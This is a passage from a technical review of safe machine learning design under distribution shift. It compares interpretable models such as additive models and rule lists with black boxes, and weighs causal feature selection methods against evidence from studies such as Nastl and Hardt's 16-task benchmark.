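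A model can also be unreadable because its owner keeps it secret. American courts making bail and parole decisions use a commercial tool called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin infers from its documentation that people could read COMPAS if the company published it.

### Why an attached explanation does not count

Tools that explain a complex model after training often fit a simpler model to its predictions. Varshney and Alemzadeh exclude these tools from inherently safe design because the simpler model is not the rule that makes the predictions. Rudin adds that if an explanation matched the model everywhere, the original model would be unnecessary. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

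Distribution shift can widen the gap between a model and an explanation of it. Suppose a model decides by one feature, an explanation describes it as using another, and the two features match in 95% of training cases. The explanation then agrees with the model in 95% of those cases and looks reliable. If the features match in only half the cases at a new hospital, agreement falls to 50% there, when people need to foresee the model's errors.

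The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears not to be linear and may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, its decisions wouldn't necessarily be fair, but correcting them would require a different fix.

### Additive models with pairwise terms

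An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, it adds them on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant and each $f_j$ is a curve that a person can plot. Each pairwise term $f_{jk}$ covers two features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and a person can plot it as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every $f_j$ is a straight line and there are no pairwise terms.

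The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used type of generalized additive model (GAM). *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes how it learns its curves by gradient boosting. Each tree uses only one feature, so the trees add up to one curve per feature. The program takes the features in turn and repeats this cycle until performance on held-out data stops improving.

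To add pairwise terms, the designer then ranks pairs of features by how much a joint term would reduce the remaining error. According to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), the usual ranking measure, FAST, dates from the first of these models. The pneumonia data have 46 features, which means 46 curves but 1,035 possible pairs, each with its own heat map. That is too many to read, so designers who want a readable model keep only a few pairs.

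Taking the features in turn also affects the curves. When two features carry the same information, the EBM tends to divide the effect between them, whereas ordinary boosting, which picks whichever feature reduces the error most at each step, may give nearly all of it to one.

### Rule lists, sparse trees and monotonic curves

A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first match decides. Rudin gives this one for predicting arrest within two years, which a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

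- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

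where size is the number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a rule stays only if it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point. Older programs added conditions one at a time and might use 200 where five would do. CORELS proves that no other list scores better, and took less than a minute on the Florida data. Sparse decision trees follow the same principle, with the number of leaves as the size.

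At $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty excludes any rule about a disease that affects one patient in 200, even if the rule is always right. It therefore keeps out true rules about small groups as well as spurious ones. Chang and colleagues found a related problem when they compared a standard EBM with a greedier version that relied on fewer features. On census income data, the greedy version's loss was 5% higher overall but 19% higher for the smallest racial group (271 people).

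A monotonicity constraint forces a prediction to move in only one direction as a feature increases, so that predicted risk, for example, never falls as blood loss rises. Designers can also impose it on boosted trees, where it rules out this particular fault even though the model as a whole is unreadable. Because the constraint holds for every input, including those far from the training data, it is closer to inherently safe design than deleting a rule is. But someone has to identify the hazard and know the right direction beforehand. The constraint also restricts only the named feature, so a correlated one can still reproduce the forbidden pattern.

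### The accuracy cost

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, though designers often choose complex models because they expect them to be more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models led her team to correct the data and some false assumptions about it, which improved the predictions significantly.

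Rudin also reports that the three-rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. If clerks enter each answer wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three. She therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version of her proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable alternatives are.

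The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) took the opposite view, that additive models are known to perform worse than more complex ones. Chang and colleagues tested this on ten datasets. Their EBMs had no pairwise terms, and the table gives the AUC on test data:

| Dataset | EBM | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees that combine features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
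| Income | 0.930 | 0.909 | 0.912 | 0.930 |
| Arrest after release | 0.743 | 0.727 | 0.674 | 0.745 |
| Death from pneumonia | 0.853 | 0.837 | 0.845 | 0.848 |
| Death in intensive care (MIMIC-II) | 0.834 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.847 |
| Average of all ten | 0.866 | 0.853 | 0.855 | 0.866 |

On average the EBM matched boosted trees, so the survey's general claim looks wrong for tabular data. But on the intensive care data the EBM scored 0.026 below the random forest, and pairwise terms might have recovered some of that difference. The arrest data favour simple rules because nothing predicts arrest very well. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages on images, where even defining readability is hard.

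Readable models can also take more work to build. Rudin says they need expert knowledge and sometimes very difficult computation. Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that the methods designed to produce the simplest models took significantly longer to train.

### The argument from many near-equal models

Rudin offers a reason to expect accurate readable models in many fields. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss $L$ is within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best model $f^*$:

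$$\{f : L(f) \leq L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

A finite dataset is often too small to distinguish such models reliably. For example, an accuracy of 90% measured on 1,000 test cases is uncertain by about two percentage points either way. Random forests, neural networks and other methods often perform similarly on the same data although their formulas differ, so Rudin suspects that the set of such models is often large. She argues that a large and varied set probably contains a readable model. She presents this as a theory that would explain her experience, and the table is consistent with it.

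The argument helps more with some faults than with others. A false rule about a small group has little effect on average loss, so a model without it will probably also be in the set. But the shortcut in the earlier numerical example raised training accuracy by 15 points, so no model without it would be in the set. A designer who wanted such a model would have to choose it despite its lower accuracy on the training data.

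### Editing a term, and how the rule can return

Additive models make some corrections easy. Suppose a history of asthma contributes −0.3 to the log-odds of death, and a patient with asthma has a predicted risk of 10%. The odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. Setting the asthma term to zero multiplies the odds by $e^{0.3} = 1.35$, which gives 0.15 and a risk of $0.15/1.15$, or about 13%. The same change would raise a 2% risk to about 2.7% and leave predictions for patients without asthma unchanged.

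The edit removes a false reassurance but doesn't give the correct risk. If untreated asthma actually adds 0.4 to the log-odds, the first patient's risk should be about 18%, but the model can't learn that 0.4 from records of treated patients.

A designer might instead delete the feature and retrain. Suppose 10% of patients have asthma, 5% of them die, and 12% of other patients die. The records also show who has an inhaler: 80% of patients with asthma and 5% of the rest. Having one makes no difference to survival once asthma is known. The predicted risks are then:

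| Model | Asthma, inhaler | Asthma, no inhaler | No asthma, inhaler | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 5% | 12% | 12% |
| Asthma effect edited out | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Retrained without asthma | 7.5% | 11.8% | 7.5% | 11.8% |

After retraining, the model uses the inhaler as a proxy for asthma. The inhaler term is −0.50, about half the size of the asthma term it replaced (−0.95), and most asthma patients still get a misleadingly low risk. People who have inhalers for other reasons now get one too, although the original model assessed their risk correctly. It is therefore safer to keep the asthma feature during training, so that its own term absorbs its effect, and remove that term afterwards.

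Even this may leave part of the rule behind, because an EBM's training cycle might divide the effect between asthma and the inhaler, and removing one term would then remove only part of it. A pairwise term can also contain the effect. For example, a model that subtracts 0.3 for asthma makes the same predictions as one that has no separate asthma term but has a joint term for asthma and age that subtracts 0.3 for patients with asthma at every age. In the second model the asthma plot is flat, so a reader who checks only that plot will find nothing to fix. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) reviews several such ambiguities and urges restraint in calling these models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use.

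Deleting a feature can also make predictions worse for the people it describes. When Chang and colleagues retrained the income model without race, its loss rose by 0.15% overall but by 5.6% among the 311 people recorded as American Indian or Eskimo. Retraining without the sex feature raised the loss by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men.

### Whether people notice errors

Rudin is confident that readers notice a model's faults, though experiments give less reason for confidence. In the chest X-ray study, the network picked up on the word "portable" on some images, which indicates the type of machine. She writes that an interpretable model would have exposed this.

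In four experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*) asked 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight and whether people could see its coefficients. All versions almost always predicted the same price for a given apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

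In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. On ordinary apartments, they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than other participants did, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The experiment also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its predicted price was much too high. People who could see this coefficient gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

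A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the third, people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, and the harmful effect of transparency disappeared. It reappeared in the fourth experiment, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment itself.

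The participants were members of the public judging single cases, and nobody asked them to look for a bad coefficient. The researchers found one themselves by reading the formula, which overvalued bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments to exploit that flaw. They remark that this would have been harder with a black box. The study is therefore evidence against showing the formula by default to everyone who uses a model. It gives little reason not to let a specialist review the formula before deployment, and the researchers' own experience slightly supports such a review.

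### Equally accurate models that tell different stories

A specialist usually reviews one model, though many others may fit the data equally well. Chang and colleagues compared several additive models of the Florida arrest data. The greedy EBM showed almost no effect of race, while a model made of smooth curves (splines) showed a strong one. Their AUCs were 0.745 and 0.743, a difference too small to choose between them. The greedy model may have included the effect of race in correlated features, so a reviewer who saw only that model could have approved it without knowing to check for such an effect.

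The method of fitting also determines which oddities a reader can see. In the intensive care data, someone had filled in missing values of an oxygen measurement with the average, 332. Doctors usually skip this measurement for healthier patients, so the risk of death drops sharply at exactly 332. The EBM's curve showed the drop. The spline model's curve couldn't bend that sharply, so it smoothed the drop out and underestimated the risk for patients with values between 300 and 600. Only the EBM's curve would have let a reader anticipate trouble if a hospital later filled the gaps with another number.

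Jagged curves can mislead too. The EBM's predicted risk dipped at blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225, and Chang and colleagues think this is because doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds. But when the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still learned sudden changes at 175 and 225. A dip in the plot could therefore reflect treatment, like the asthma rule, or come from the fitting method.

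Testing on new data may not show which model to trust. In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026), a temporal validation on 9,255 heart transplant patients gave an AUC of 0.647 for the EBM and 0.645 for a spline model. Even if every method produced the same plot, it would still describe a correlation. The asthma curve, for example, looks the same whether asthma protects people or their doctors do. Zapata Gonzalez points out in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (2026) that a model can be completely transparent without revealing what causes what.

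### What clinicians changed

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a tool that lets people edit an additive model's curves on screen. Two physicians on the research team used it, one on a model of childhood sepsis and the other on the pneumonia model.

The sepsis model used the records of 26,564 children to predict who would receive treatment for sepsis. Its temperature curve had a peak at about 96°F that made no medical sense, so the physician removed it. Predicted risk also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened this dip so that the model wouldn't make very feverish children look healthier than they were. At higher temperatures, the curve should have kept rising but had small dips. The tool used isotonic regression to replace that stretch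 with the closest curve that never falls. For example, if successive scores were 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, with equal numbers of children at each, isotonic regression would change the middle two to 0.4.

In the pneumonia model, the team removed the asthma effect, so the model gave asthma patients an average risk. The model also gave people over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger. The team raised the risk for the over-100s to that of slightly younger patients, and the tool showed that this affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample, a disproportionate number of them women. Two of the 28 became false alarms, so measured accuracy fell by 0.04 percentage points.

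That figure is a poor test of an edit because, if low risk in the records reflects good treatment, a correct edit should make the model fit the records worse. Whether the edits help depends on how patients fare when doctors use the edited model, but Wang and colleagues measured the edits' effects only on past data. The study shows that a physician who reads a model can find implausible patterns and remove them in a single session. It provides weaker evidence that the changes were right, since the physicians belonged to the team and could only guess why several of the patterns were there.

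Experts may also disagree about what counts as a fault. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to examine a model of loan repayment that gave a lower score to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought the pattern made sense, perhaps because such applicants have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one because other features already covered experience and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another wouldn't change it without consulting a finance expert. One participant worried that people could add "whatever relationship they want" to a model.

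Some participants already dealt with strange patterns in their own work by removing the feature or retraining until the pattern disappeared, but both methods can leave a proxy in place. One participant said that smoothing bumps and enforcing monotonicity had made models more accurate in deployment, which is encouraging but only an anecdote.

### Whether readable models lose less under shift

The most direct recent test favours additive models. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared an additive model built from smooth curves with LightGBM's boosted trees on 40 datasets with numerical outcomes. They cut a connected region out of the middle of each dataset, trained the models on the rest and tested them on the missing region. They used a search program to look for regions that made the task progressively harder. The additive model's performance dropped less than LightGBM's, and the difference was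 statistically significant ($p = 0.006$).

A small example shows why this might happen. Suppose the outcome is $y = 2x$ and the training data cover 0 to 3 and 7 to 10. A smooth curve can predict about 10 at $x = 5$. Trees place one step somewhere between 3 and 7, so they predict 6 or 14. If this is the reason, the advantage comes from smoothness rather than readability, because an EBM is readable but is also made of trees and would have the same step. The winning model also included a term for every pair of features, which means 435 surfaces to inspect for 30 features.

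The test also covered only one kind of covariate shift, in which new cases fall in an unfamiliar region. Dimitriadis and colleagues deliberately left out shifts in which correlations from the training data stop holding, which make a spurious rule dangerous. Smooth curves offer no obvious protection against those shifts, since a smooth model can learn the asthma rule as easily as a jagged one.

Results from cell biology are less favourable to simple models. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) trained linear models and boosted trees on gene activity measured two days into an experiment. All did poorly on measurements from day seven. The study suggests that the cells' response had changed, which neither a simpler nor a more complex model could have predicted. Billa and colleagues also included shifted test data in their benchmark, but they compared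 readable methods only with one another.

All these tests used models that no one had edited after training. Varshney and Alemzadeh expect readable models to be safer because a person corrects them before they are used, as the IBM team did with its resignation rules. To test that, researchers would have to give reviewers both readable and unreadable models, let them make any changes they wanted, and then measure how the models perform under a shift the reviewers hadn't seen.

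## Predicting only from causes of the outcome

Reviewers can delete a bad rule only if they notice it. The other half of Varshney and Alemzadeh's remedy is to select, before training, only the features that influence the outcome. A theorem supports this choice when shifts may be arbitrarily large, but tests on real data, where shifts are usually milder, have mostly produced evidence against it.

### Why causes are the safest choice in the worst case

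Suppose that an outcome follows from its direct causes by a fixed rule, plus noise:

$$Y = f(X_C) + e$$

Here $X_C$ stands for the direct causes, and the noise $e$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The data may also contain other features, such as effects of the outcome. An intervention sets features to chosen values without changing the rule or the noise. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) restates the standard theorem that $f$ has the lowest worst-case error of all predictors over all such interventions.

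For squared error the proof takes a few lines. Let an intervention set the features to the values $a$, and let $a_C$ be the part of $a$ that concerns the causes. The outcome becomes $f(a_C) + e$, so a predictor $g$ has the expected error

$$\sigma^2 + \big(f(a_C) - g(a)\big)^2$$

The error of $f$ is $\sigma^2$ under every intervention. Any other predictor disagrees with $f$ at some values of the features, and an intervention that produces those values raises that predictor's error above $\sigma^2$. If both predictors are linear, the disagreement can grow without limit, and so can the other predictor's error.

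The theorem assumes that the features include every direct cause and that the rule linking causes to outcome is the same in the new domain. A designer must also be able to learn $f$ from the training data, so Tople, Sharma and Nori (2020), in *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*, require that any feature values possible in the new domain also be possible in training. They compare upper limits on how much a model's error can rise in a new domain. When the causes fully determine the outcome, the limit for a causal model is never higher than the limit for a model that uses all features. When there is noise, they prove this only for the worst new domain. The result doesn't show that the causal model will do better in any particular domain, because a model with a smaller upper limit can still have a larger error.

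### A worked example with one cause and one symptom

Let $x$ be a patient's exposure to a toxin, $y$ the severity of the resulting illness and $r$ a symptom:

$$y = x + e, \qquad r = s\,y + n$$

The quantities $x$, $e$ and $n$ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The number $s$ measures how strongly the illness produces the symptom. The exposure is a causal feature, and the symptom is an anti-causal one.

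Suppose that $s = 1$ in the training data. Then $r - x = e + n$, and on average half of this difference is $e$. The best predictor is therefore $x + (r - x)/2$, or $(x + r)/2$. In a domain with a different $s$, its expected squared error is

$$\frac{(1-s)^2 + (2-s)^2 + 1}{4}$$

A predictor that uses $x$ alone always has an error of 1, the variance of $e$.

| Strength of the symptom, $s$ | Error with $x$ and $r$, trained at $s = 1$ | Error with $x$ alone | Error with $x$ and $r$ after retraining in the new domain |
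|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Using both features is better as long as $s$ stays between about 0.38 and 2.62. The symptom is still worth using as a feature if a new drug halves it, but not if the drug eliminates it.

If $s$ could only stay at 1 or fall to 0, dropping the symptom would lower the expected error once the chance of a fall exceeded one in two. If the alternative were a reversal to −1, a chance of one in six would be enough. The theorem is about the worst case only, so it doesn't require estimates of these chances. Relying on it is useful when nobody knows them, but it sacrifices a lot of accuracy when large shifts are very unlikely.

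The last column shows that the symptom is as informative at $s = -1$ as it was in training, though its relationship to the outcome is reversed. A designer with outcomes from the new domain would keep using it. Predicting from exposure alone is best only when the designer must choose a predictor before knowing what has changed.

### Hazards that a causal filter would miss

Diagnosis relies heavily on the effects of disease. The shadows on a chest X-ray are effects of pneumonia, so a model that predicts only from causes could not use the image and would have to diagnose pneumonia from facts such as age and smoking. Tople and colleagues accept that predicting a disease may require its symptoms, but warn that using symptoms means assuming nobody will intervene on them.

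The filter would also have kept the asthma feature in the pneumonia project, because asthma does influence a patient's chance of dying. The theorem doesn't apply to those data, because the records left out intensive care, another direct cause of survival. If the records had included treatment, and enough asthma patients had been treated in different ways, a causal model could in principle have estimated the risk at home. Nastl and Hardt name pneumonia deaths outside hospital as one of two tasks where earlier research suggests that causal methods could be useful.

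The second assumption, that the mechanism stays the same, can also fail. Nastl and Hardt cite research on small classes, which may have improved teaching results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. Small classes could be a cause of better results in both states and still be a poor basis for using data from one state to predict results in the other.

### Finding causes by invariant causal prediction

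When nobody knows which features are causes, data from several domains can help. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction in 2016. It rests on the idea that the outcome should depend on its direct causes in the same way everywhere:

1. List every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the outcome's distribution given those features is the same in all the training domains.
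3. Keep the sets that pass.
4. Return only the features that belong to every set that passed.

If the mechanism is stable and the data include all the direct causes, the full set of causes should pass the test. Any feature that appears in every passing set must then be a direct cause, unless the test wrongly rejected the full set of causes.

The example with exposure and a symptom shows how this works. Suppose that in domain A the exposure has variance 1 and $s = 1$, while in domain B the exposure has variance 4 and $s = 0.5$:

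| Features | Best predictor and error in A | Best predictor and error in B | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, error 2 | 0, error 5 | No |
| $x$ | $x$, error 1 | $x$, error 1 | Yes |
| $r$ | $0.67r$, error 0.67 | $1.11r$, error 2.22 | No |
| $x$ and $r$ | $0.5x + 0.5r$, error 0.5 | $0.8x + 0.4r$, error 0.8 | No |

Only the exposure passes, so the method finds the cause. But if the exposure had the same variance in both domains, the severity of the illness would have the same distribution in both, and the empty set would also pass. The method would then return nothing, because the empty set and the set containing $x$ share no features. It can identify a cause only when the domains differ in a way that makes its omission detectable.

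An empty answer makes no false claim, but it gives the designer no model. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) reports that empty answers are common in practice. Hidden confounders can even prevent every set from passing, as happened when Kostin and colleagues tried the method on measurements of gene activity in single cells.

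### Learning a stable representation by invariant risk minimisation

The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature and passes a billion at 30. For images, choosing among single pixels would make little sense anyway. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimisation in 2019, which learns new features from the old ones instead of selecting among them. In its ideal form it has four steps:

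1. Choose a transformation $\phi$ that turns the raw features into a smaller or cleaner set.
2. In each training domain, find the best final predictor based on $\phi(X)$.
3. Accept $\phi$ only if one predictor $w$ is the best in all the domains at once.
4. Among the accepted transformations, choose the one with the lowest total training error.

If $R^d$ is the expected loss in training domain $d$, the problem is

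$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_d R^d(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{where } w \text{ minimises } R^d(w \circ \phi) \text{ in every } d$$

As Nastl and Hardt note, Rosenfeld and colleagues identified major failure cases of the method in 2021. A small extension of the example shows one way it can fail. Suppose the illness has two symptoms, $r_1$ and $r_2$, each with its own independent noise of variance 1. In the first training domain their strengths are 1 and 0.5, and in the second they are 0.5 and 1. Neither symptom is stable, but their sum is:

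$$r_1 + r_2 = 1.5\,y + \text{noise}$$

This holds in both domains, so a transformation that keeps $x$ and $r_1 + r_2$ passes the test in step 3. Its error is about 0.47, compared with 1 for $x$ alone. The method therefore selects it, even though it was meant to exclude features like $r_1 + r_2$. If both symptoms disappear in a new domain, the error rises to about 1.53.

A third training domain in which both strengths are 1 would expose the problem, because no combination of the two symptoms has the same strength in all three domains. With more unstable features, a designer would generally need more domains to rule out every misleading combination. A hospital network with hundreds of test results but data from only four sites could easily have too few domains.

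### Anchor regression as a compromise

The causal predictor guards against shifts of any size. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, lets the designer set a limit. It uses an anchor, a recorded variable that comes from outside the system and shifts it, such as the domain a case belongs to. It divides the squared error of a linear model into a part found within domains and a part due to differences between them, and multiplies the second part by a number $\gamma$:

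$$\text{error within domains} + \gamma \times \text{error between domains}$$

When $\gamma = 1$, this is ordinary regression on the pooled data. A larger $\gamma$ penalises reliance on features that move between domains.

For example, suppose that $r = y + n + d$, where $d$ is $+1$ in half of the training domains and $-1$ in the rest, perhaps because laboratories calibrate their instruments differently. A predictor that gives the symptom a weight $b$ and the exposure a weight $1 - b$ has the penalised error

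$$(1-b)^2 + b^2 + \gamma b^2$$

which is lowest at $b = 1/(2 + \gamma)$. The table gives the error in new domains with different values of $d$:

| Predictor | Weight on the symptom | $d = 0$ | $d = 2$ | $d = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression ($\gamma = 1$) | 1/3 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 4$ | 1/6 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 16$ | 1/18 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
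| Exposure only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each choice of $\gamma$ gives the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large as those in training. In this example that error is $1 - 1/(2 + \gamma)$, which is below 1 for every finite $\gamma$. So whenever the shift has a known limit, however large, using the symptom to some extent gives a lower worst-case error than ignoring it.

In safety engineering terms, this is a safety reserve rather than inherently safe design, because it reduces reliance on an unstable feature without removing it. The guarantee also covers only shifts similar in kind to those in training. If the symptom reversed to $s = -1$ instead, the predictor with $\gamma = 4$ would have an error of 1.5, which is lower than the equal-weight predictor's 3.5 but higher than the error from using exposure alone.

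### Nastl and Hardt's test on 16 tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features help on real tabular data. They used 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, most of them from the TableShift benchmark. Each task had a natural division into domains. They consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner to class the features, as in this example for predicting diabetes:

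| Class | Criterion | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly influences the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal | Every causal feature, plus those that plausibly influence the outcome, even if the outcome may influence them too | Obesity, diet, exercise, current smoking |
| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly influences it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease, health insurance |

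They classed 4 of the 25 features in this task as causal, 17 as arguably causal (including those 4) and 6 as anti-causal. The causal class was deliberately strict, and in two intensive care tasks it contained 5 of 7,491 features.

For each task and class, they trained boosted trees, several kinds of neural network, and models using methods designed to withstand shift. They tuned the models only on data from the training domains, then measured accuracy in those domains and in a new one. The main results came from about 42,000 trained models.

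On all 16 tasks, the models with all the features had the best accuracy in both the training domains and the new domain, although some of the leads were within statistical error. The arguably causal features did at least as well as the strictly causal ones on every task. Causal features also did not reduce the loss of accuracy between domains, and on seven tasks that loss was significantly smaller for the models with all the features than for the causal models.

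The one exception on the shift gap was hospital mortality, where the causal models lost less accuracy because they predicted the more common outcome, survival, for every patient. That makes their predictions stable, but it also means they can't warn doctors about patients at risk of dying. On seven of the 16 tasks, causal models more or less predicted the most common outcome for everyone.

Five tasks had anti-causal features. Models that used only these features did no better than a constant prediction in the training domains, and on two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks. This fits the earlier example, where a symptom is useful alongside a cause unless its strength changes a great deal.

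Automated methods did not support the hypothesis either. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, invariant risk minimisation and four related methods did not outperform ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt applied invariant causal prediction to six tasks, and it found causes in only one. Another search method identified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly an effect.

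Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in classifying the features could explain their results. They removed single features from the causal set, added single features to the arguably causal set and tried 500 random subsets for each task. The only exception came from predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, where dropping the skill that the question tested improved accuracy at new schools. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so the exception doesn't favour causal features.

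They conclude that the theorem's assumptions rarely hold in data like these, but they do not claim to have refuted the theorem itself. They also conclude that people who recommend causal methods should produce real datasets on which the methods succeed. They suggest a reason for the strong results with all the features. If domains differ only in how often each combination of features occurs, the best predictor in one domain is also the best in the others, so a designer should approximate it as well as possible.

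The study is better evidence of how much accuracy a causal filter loses than of whether it makes a system safer. The loss was large in both the old domain and the new one. But the study measured only average accuracy, under shifts found in archived data. It did not test what happens when doctors act on a model's predictions, or report whether errors fell on the people who would suffer most from them. A filter could do badly on all of the study's tests and still prevent a rare disaster, though a designer would need a specific reason to expect that.

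A less drastic filter looks much cheaper. Reddy and colleagues used the same three nested sets of features on eight of the tasks and reported the average accuracy:

| Method and test data | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, training domains | 81.24% | 84.84% | 85.22% |
| Boosted trees, new domain | 69.92% | 76.72% | 77.00% |
| Neural network, new domain | 69.70% | 73.84% | 73.29% |
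| Invariant risk minimisation, new domain | 61.21% | 62.96% | 64.89% |

For boosted trees, keeping only the strictly causal features lowered performance in the new domain by about 7 points, while keeping the arguably causal ones lowered it by 0.3. The neural network did slightly better with only the arguably causal features. A designer who distrusts a feature with no plausible influence on the outcome can therefore often drop it with little loss of performance, although the loss on a particular task could be larger than these averages.

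The figures depend on the set-up, since the models in this table used randomly chosen settings. *When Shifts Happen*, by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, gives the neural network 80.89% in new domains on a slide for a 2026 conference talk, against 73.29% here. Invariant risk minimisation came well behind in both versions.

### Were the "causal" features stable?

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that the tests were not a fair test of causal prediction. They re-examined the three tasks on which causal models trailed by the most: income, public health insurance and voting. In Nastl and Hardt's plots, many of the features classed as causal or arguably causal had the largest concept shifts. In the income data, for example, place of birth and race shifted strongly, while many non-causal features hardly shifted.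 Models with all the features could rely on the stable ones.

They infer that either the classification was wrong or there were unrecorded confounders. Both are possible, but a genuine cause can also appear to shift when one looks at it alone, because the other causes may have changed. The insurance task is a special case because its domains separate people with a disability from people without one, so it is unsurprising that features recording poor sight or memory behaved differently.

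Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the model with all the features did better without concept shift and the causal model did better when the effect of the other features reversed. The simulation is less convincing than it sounds. Its formula was

$$y = a x + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise}$$

with $s$ changing from 1 to −1. They call the features $r$ non-causal, but $r$ helps to produce $y$ in this formula, so reversing $s$ changes the outcome's own mechanism. The result shows that reliance on a relationship is harmful if it reverses. It doesn't show that being a cause is what made $x$ reliable.

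The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Nastl and Hardt also blame the theorem's assumptions. For safe design, a designer needs to be able to tell in advance when those assumptions hold. A feature that was stable across past domains may not be stable in the next. In these three tasks, careful classification by experts did not identify the stable features, which counts against using it as the only safeguard.

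### Hidden confounding and the value of proxies

Reddy and colleagues attribute the results to hidden confounding. When the confounder's distribution changes between domains, the relationship between the recorded causes and the outcome can change too. Leaving out non-causal features removes information about the confounder.

The two towns from the earlier example, where smoking was the hidden confounder, show how a non-causal feature can help. Suppose the records include stained fingers, which 90% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have, regardless of whether they have a cough or the disease. Stained fingers don't cause the disease, and the disease doesn't cause them, but they are a proxy for smoking:

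| People with a cough | Disease in the town where 20% smoke | Disease in the town where 60% smoke |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 44% |
| With stained fingers | 48% | 50% |
| Without stained fingers | 13% | 24% |

The proxy, which a strict causal filter would have discarded, nearly removes the difference between the towns for people with stained fingers and reduces it for the others.

Reddy and colleagues prove that adding informative features of this kind reduces concept shift under certain conditions, including that the features are transformed without losing information. They also argue that when a hidden confounder shifts, a model should learn relationships specific to each domain instead of one invariant rule. In one simulation, the outcome rose with a feature inside every domain, but a line fitted to the pooled data sloped downwards. Invariant risk minimisation also got the direction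 wrong. A model that also received summary statistics for each domain, such as the feature's average and spread, recovered the correct direction.

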